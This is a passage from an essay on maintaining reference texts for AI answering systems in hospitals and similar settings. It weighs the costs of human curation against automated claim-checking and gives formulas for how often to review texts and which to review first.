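Critics have good reason to suspect commercial motives. Publishers that sell edited texts benefit if regulators treat those texts as a safety requirement, and the Ross case shows that a publisher may refuse to supply a rival. Thomson Reuters, the publisher in that case, had used its headnotes to train its own AI search. Individual editors can also have financial interests, as when members of guideline panels take money from drug companies. Disclosure helps with individual editors, but a better answer for publishers is to set requirements by result, such as how quickly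 a system stops giving a superseded dose, and have outsiders measure it. A hospital's pharmacists, a public body or an automated system could then meet the same standard without buying from a particular company.

The charge of gatekeeping is harder to answer. An editor who may remove unsafe texts can also remove unwelcome ones, and users of an AI system may never learn that a different view existed. The trainees' doubts about whom the guidelines represent suggest that an official text can be too narrow even when it is up to date. Editors should therefore be able to withdraw a text only on grounds that others can check, such as a retraction, a replacement by the issuing body or a dose that differs from the committee's decision. When experts disagree about the evidence, editors can keep both texts and label them with their authors and the disagreement. Readers should still be able to see withdrawn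 pages, with the reason for withdrawal and a way to appeal. NICE's reversal on tirzepatide shows that a query from outside can expose faulty reasoning. These rules won't stop an editor from choosing a biased corpus in the first place, but they make later removals visible.

A shared editor's mistake can reach every hospital at once. If 100 hospitals each have their own editor, and each editor has a 2% chance of entering the new veldoran limit wrongly, then on average two hospitals will have a wrong page. If one editor with the same 2% chance does the work for all 100, the average is still two, but there is a 98% chance that every page is right and a 2% chance that every page is wrong. With separate editors, a wrong page would also differ from the correct ones, so anyone who compared them could discover the error.

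A shared editor can be checked more thoroughly, and one correction reaches all the hospitals. A second reader who caught 80% of mistakes would lower the risk from 2% to 0.4%. That reduces the average harm, but a mistake that both people missed would still reach every hospital. Setting different powers for different actions would help more. One editor could withdraw a page immediately, since a mistaken withdrawal only leaves users without an answer and is easy to reverse. Publishing a new dose would need a second person who works from the committee's decision, not the first editor's draft. Hospitals should also keep an independent source for their most dangerous drugs, even if it is only a pharmacist's list of maximum doses, so that staff can check the shared page against it.

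## How the costs and benefits of curation and verification grow

A second reader or a pharmacist's own list of maximum doses costs money that a hospital could spend on automated checks instead. A short calculation shows whether editing or checking is cheaper in a given case, but finding out which prevents more wrong answers requires a different calculation.

### What a review and a check cost

Let $D$ be the number of documents, $r$ the number of reviews each one gets per year and $c$ the cost of a review. Let $Q$ be the number of answers per year and $k$ the cost of checking one. The yearly costs are

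$$\text{curation} = D \times r \times c \qquad\qquad \text{verification} = Q \times k$$

In an invented example, reviewing 2,000 documents four times a year at $150 per review costs $1.2 million, as much as checking 60 million answers at two cents each. With only a million answers a year, each check would have to cost $1.20 for verification to cost as much as curation.

Whether $150 is realistic depends on what a review involves. Specialists who read articles for the Comparative Toxicogenomics Database usually need about 20 minutes per article, but they needed 4.2 minutes in a pilot with articles mostly about drugs and diseases, according to *A CTD–Pfizer collaboration*. *How much does curation cost?* (Karp, 2016) calculates that EcoCyc, a database about the bacterium *E. coli*, spent $2.1 million on curating 9,606 articles over five years, or $219 each. That figure leaves out software and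 quality assurance, and it would be about $320 if all the curators worked at an American university. A full systematic review costs more than $140,000 and takes 67 weeks on average, according to *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*. So $150 may cover a hospital pharmacist's check on whether the national committee has changed a dose limit, but not the committee's own work, which all the country's hospitals share.

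Since most reviews find nothing to change, it also helps to separate looking from rewriting. If a look costs $c_1$, a rewrite costs $c_2$ and texts go out of date at a rate of $a$ per year, the yearly cost is roughly

$$D\,(r\,c_1 + a\,c_2)$$

Suppose checking a document takes 20 minutes at a hypothetical $60 an hour, 12% of the documents need rewriting each year, and each rewrite costs $320. Checking 2,000 documents every quarter and rewriting those that need it then costs about $237,000 a year, a fifth of the first estimate. *Developing and applying a 'living guidelines' approach to WHO recommendations* describes similar savings from updating reviews and convening panels only for recommendations that are likely to change.

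Two cents is a realistic price for an automated check. *GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that splits a legal answer into claims and has the model compare each claim with its cited source in a separate session. On 185 questions, this cost about 0.9 cents more per answer than a single unchecked draft with GPT-5.4 mini, and 3.9 cents more with GPT-5.4. Checking with fixed rules costs far less when the facts are in labelled fields instead of prose. In *VERITYGATE* (2026), software typically checked 14 claims against such data in 9 microseconds. At the reported speed of 88,000 checks a second, one processor core could do 60 million in about 11 minutes. So if an editor enters "superseded" in a status field, software can run that important check at almost no cost.

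Human checks cost far more. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026), three professional annotators checked claims from AI answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. Checking each claim cost about $7.50, and the average answer had 11.3 claims, or about $85 per answer.

When an automated check raises false alarms, people have to review what it flags, which adds to the cost. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested how well models find invented or garbled references in bibliographies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 92% of the bad references and wrongly flagged 16% of the good ones. If 2% of references are bad, it flags about 18 in every 100, and fewer than two of those are bad. If it costs $7.50 to have a person settle each flag, as in the Japanese study, the cost per reference rises from a cent or two to more than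 $1.30. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged only 5% of the good references but missed more than half of the bad ones.

An assistant that answers in seconds can't wait for a person to settle a flag, so it has to withhold the answer or add a warning. When flags are wrong, users lose sound answers or learn to ignore the warnings. In this test, the model raised more false alarms when it could look things up, because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one database didn't list it. A two-step design, in which rules settled the clear cases and a model judged the rest, did much better. It caught 99% of bad references and flagged 4% of good ones. The team had developed the rules alongside the test, so the design would probably do worse on other collections of references.

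### How often to review a text

If texts go out of date at a constant rate $a$, the chance that a text is outdated $t$ years after its last review is $1 - e^{-at}$. Averaging this over the interval $T$ between reviews gives the share of texts that is outdated at a typical moment:

$$U = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \left(1 - e^{-at}\right)dt = 1 - \frac{1 - e^{-aT}}{aT}$$

Cho and Garcia-Molina derived the matching formula for the share of a search engine's stored web pages that is still current in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*. American guidelines have a half-life of 5.8 years, so $a$ is $\ln 2 / 5.8 \approx 0.12$ per year. The table applies this rate to 2,000 documents at an illustrative price of 150 dollars per review. The last column divides the extra cost of each step by the number of outdated texts it removes.

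| Review | Cost per year (dollars) | Share outdated | Outdated texts | Extra dollars per outdated text avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every five years | 60,000 | 24.7% | 494 | |
| Yearly | 300,000 | 5.7% | 115 | 630 |
| Quarterly | 1,200,000 | 1.5% | 30 | 10,500 |
| Monthly | 3,600,000 | 0.5% | 10 | 122,000 |

For short intervals, the outdated share is close to $aT/2$, so halving the interval halves the share but doubles the cost. The formula also assumes that editors correct a text on the day they review it. A delay of 29 days, NICE's average for COVID-19 advice, would add about one percentage point, or 19 outdated texts. Removing that delay could therefore reduce the outdated share about as much as moving from quarterly to monthly review.

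Studies often find that texts do not go out of date at a constant rate. Of the American guidelines behind the 5.8-year figure, 90% were still valid after 3.6 years, while a constant rate predicts 65%. One likely reason is that a guideline counts as outdated only after several of its recommendations have failed. If the guidelines were reviewed every 3.6 years, the formula would predict that 19% were outdated on average, but the measured share would never have exceeded about 10%. Individual recommendations in the Spanish study showed the opposite pattern, with the yearly failure rate falling from 8% to about 4%.

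NICE's COVID-19 advice fits the formula even less well. McFarlane and colleagues found that a quarter of the recommendations had ended by day 332, half by day 739 and three quarters by day 781. At a constant rate, three quarters would not have ended until about day 1,480. Many recommendations must have ended at nearly the same age, probably because NICE withdrew batches that it had published together.

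Texts can also change on a schedule. Cho and Garcia-Molina found that a constant rate of change described web pages well, but *Optimal Crawling Strategies for Web Search Engines* (Wolf, Squillante and colleagues, 2002) reported large departures from a constant rate on a busy website and presented a method designed to handle pages that change only at set times. A tax table that changes every April needs one review that month rather than four spread evenly over the year.

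Editors can avoid much of the cost of frequent review if they receive an alert when a text has changed. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) studies this problem for search engines whose alerts are unreliable. Suppose that alerts reveal 80% of changes and editors correct those texts within a month. Suppose also that two in three alerts are false and that editors review every text once a year. On these invented figures, about 2% of the 2,000 texts would be outdated at any time, nearly as few as with quarterly review, and the work would cost $386,000 a year, about a third as much.

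Asking specialists how often a topic needs attention also saves work. In Turner and colleagues' survey on the Australian stroke guideline, specialists gave a fixed search frequency, from monthly to yearly, in 47 assessments. These frequencies average 2.9 searches a year, about a quarter of the 12 the project began with.

### Why equal spending does not give equal safety

Two budgets of $1.2 million can leave very different numbers of wrong answers because they prevent different errors. Let $s$ be the share of answers that a source error would spoil, and $m$ the share of the remaining answers that a model error would spoil. If checks catch a share $v$ of the source errors and $w$ of the model errors, the share of wrong answers left is

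$$E = s(1 - v) + (1 - s)\,m\,(1 - w)$$

"Catch" here means that the system corrects or withholds the answer. The audit in Qian and colleagues' system flagged 88% of the poorly supported claims. But the system delivered its first draft in nearly 99% of runs, whatever the audit found, so the audit itself did not make the answers more accurate.

The table starts from invented values and changes one or two at a time, with $m$ fixed at 3%.

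| Case | $s$ | $v$ | $w$ | Wrong answers left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4% | 20% | 80% | 3.8% |
| Better texts | 1% | 20% | 80% | 1.4% |
| Better detection of source errors | 4% | 80% | 80% | 1.4% |
| Better detection of model errors | 4% | 20% | 95% | 3.3% |
| Better texts and better detection of source errors | 1% | 80% | 80% | 0.8% |

Better detection of model errors helps least here because source errors cause 85% of the wrong answers that remain at the starting point. Support checks mostly raise $w$, while raising $v$ takes a second source or a status mark. The last row shows that better texts and better detection of source errors partly replace each other. Better texts remove 2.4 percentage points of error when detection is poor but only 0.6 points when it is good.

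Combining the two calculations gives a break-even price. If 70% of answers based on an outdated text are wrong, yearly review gives a source error rate of about 4% and quarterly review about 1%. That improvement costs $900,000 a year in the example. Checks that catch 80% of source errors instead of 20% achieve the same reduction, and they cost less than the extra reviews if they add less than 1.5 cents per answer for 60 million answers a year, or less than 90 cents for one million. A model can search widely for a newer text for 90 cents, but for 1.5 cents it can do little more than the claim-by-claim comparison in Qian and colleagues' test. An organisation with many documents and few questions should therefore favour checking, and one with few documents and many questions should favour editing.

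This comparison requires measuring $v$ on the organisation's own texts, which is much harder than finding the price of a check. The measurement can also go out of date. In Kim, Brendel and Reizinger's test, Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7% of good references in May and 15% in September, although the model's name had not changed.

### What shifts the balance

Stronger models make fewer errors and are better at finding the ones they do make. If the model error rate in the starting example fell from 3% to 0.5%, 3.3% of answers would still be wrong, and source errors would cause 97% of those. Curation therefore becomes a larger part of the remaining problem as models get better at reading and writing, unless they also get better at finding faults in their sources. Cheaper models also help find these faults, because they make it affordable to search for a second source before every answer.

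The more answers a page supports, the less its upkeep costs per answer. If a $150 review keeps a page correct for a year and the page supports 2,000 answers, the review costs 7.5 cents per answer. If 100 hospitals share the page and each has that many questions, it costs less than a tenth of a cent per answer. *Biocuration* cites a survey that put the benefits of an institute's biological database services at more than 20 times its direct running costs. That figure covers everything the institute does for its users, so it doesn't measure the value of editing alone.

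Answers usually draw on some documents much more than others, so editors can save money by reviewing those documents more often than the rest. Suppose that 100 of the 2,000 documents support 80% of the answers. Reviewing those 100 monthly and the others yearly would cost $465,000, and about 1.5% of answers would draw on an outdated text. Reviewing every document quarterly would lead to the same share of outdated answers but cost $1.2 million.

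However, a page that few people consult can contain the most dangerous advice. The formula for remaining error gives a wrong visiting hour the same weight as a wrong dose, so an organisation should calculate remaining error separately for its most dangerous topics. The average detection rate may be too high for these topics, because all six models that Niwa and colleagues tested were worse at verifying claims that directly answered the question than at verifying supplementary ones. Only a quarter of the claims were direct answers, so a single average hides much of this weakness. The answers to 46% of the questions could also change over time, so the checker needs to know the date for which the answer should hold.

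Editors and automated checks may also miss the same faults. If each misses a share $p$ and their misses have a correlation of $\rho$, both miss

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1 - p)$$

With $p$ at 20%, the chance that both miss a fault is 4% if their misses are unrelated and 12% if the correlation is 0.5. The formula for remaining error has the same weakness, since it assumes checks catch the same share of faults even after editors have removed the easy ones.

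The risk is greatest when the editor relies on a model to find faults and a similar model checks the answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share errors, especially when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which tested models as judges, found that models from different providers were about as correlated as models from the same provider. Since the two results differ, a hospital can't count on reducing the risk by buying the second model from another company. A different type of model may not help much either. According to *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a judge built differently.

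Checking whether the answers agree has a similar limit, because models that consistently make the same error don't contradict each other, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out. A hospital would probably gain more from giving the checker different information, such as the committee's own list of changes, than from adding another model that reads the same page.

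### Which texts to review first

EcoCyc has to set priorities because researchers publish more about its bacterium than its curators can handle, according to *Biocuration with insufficient resources and fixed timelines*. Most organisations with a large corpus are in the same position. Cho and Garcia-Molina proved that reviewing all pages equally often keeps more of them current than reviewing each page in proportion to how often it changes. In one example, five pages change one, two, three, four and five times a day, and a search engine can make five visits a day in total. Under the best schedule, it visits each of the first four pages between 1.1 and 1.4 times a day and never visits the fifth, because a visit there achieves little before the page changes again.

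A hospital shouldn't copy this schedule directly, since a page that nobody reviews would stay in the store and keep producing wrong answers. If a text such as a list of drugs in short supply changes faster than editors can check it, they should remove the copy and have the system query the original source.

The schedule also treats all pages as equally important. Wolf and colleagues instead weight each page by the chance that the search engine shows it, that a user clicks on it, and that an outdated copy gives a wrong answer. Such weights substantially change the best schedule, according to *Online Algorithms for Estimating Change Rates of Web Pages* (2020). For an AI system, the same idea gives a score for deciding which text to review next:

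$$\text{priority} = q \times \left(1 - e^{-at}\right) \times h$$

Here $q$ is the number of answers per year that rely on the text, $t$ is the time since its last review and $h$ is the harm a wrong answer would do. If some reviews take much longer than others, editors should also divide the score by the time the review takes. The table shows how this might work at the veldoran hospital. The figures are invented, and the harm scale is one on which clinicians assign 100 points to an answer that states the wrong maximum dose.

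| Text | Answers per year | Average time between changes | Last review | Chance it is outdated | Harm | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veldoran dosing | 2,000 | 8 years | 1 year ago | 12% | 100 | 23,500 |
| Phone number for urgent procedures | 500 | 2 years | 6 months ago | 22% | 50 | 5,500 |
| Antidote for a rare poison | 5 | 10 years | 3 years ago | 26% | 1,000 | 1,300 |
| Canteen opening hours | 20,000 | 6 months | 3 months ago | 39% | 0.1 | 790 |

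Editors would put the canteen page first if they ranked pages by use or rate of change alone, and the antidote page first if they ranked them by harm alone.

The same quantities help to set a regular interval. If $h$ is in dollars and reviews are frequent enough for the outdated share to be close to $aT/2$, a text costs $qhaT/2$ per year in harm and $c/T$ in reviews. The total is lowest when

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{q\,h\,a}}$$

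Because of the square root, a text with four times the expected harm needs only twice as many reviews. The veldoran page should get about seven times as many reviews as the antidote page, because its product of use, harm and rate of change is 50 times as high. Five answers a year are also too few to estimate the harm reliably. Wolf and colleagues' method allows a minimum number of visits for each page, so a hospital could review every page where an error might kill someone at least once a year, whatever its score.

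The system's logs can show the number of answers, and clinicians can estimate the harm. The rate of change is easy to misjudge, because a lot of new research doesn't necessarily lead to new advice. The stroke guideline's editors assessed more than 100 new studies on spasticity (muscle stiffness) without changing the recommendation, but changed their advice on oral health after assessing ten. For a new text, the number of new studies is still a reasonable basis for a first guess, as the Spanish results suggest. After a text has been in use for several years, the record of its past changes is probably a better guide.
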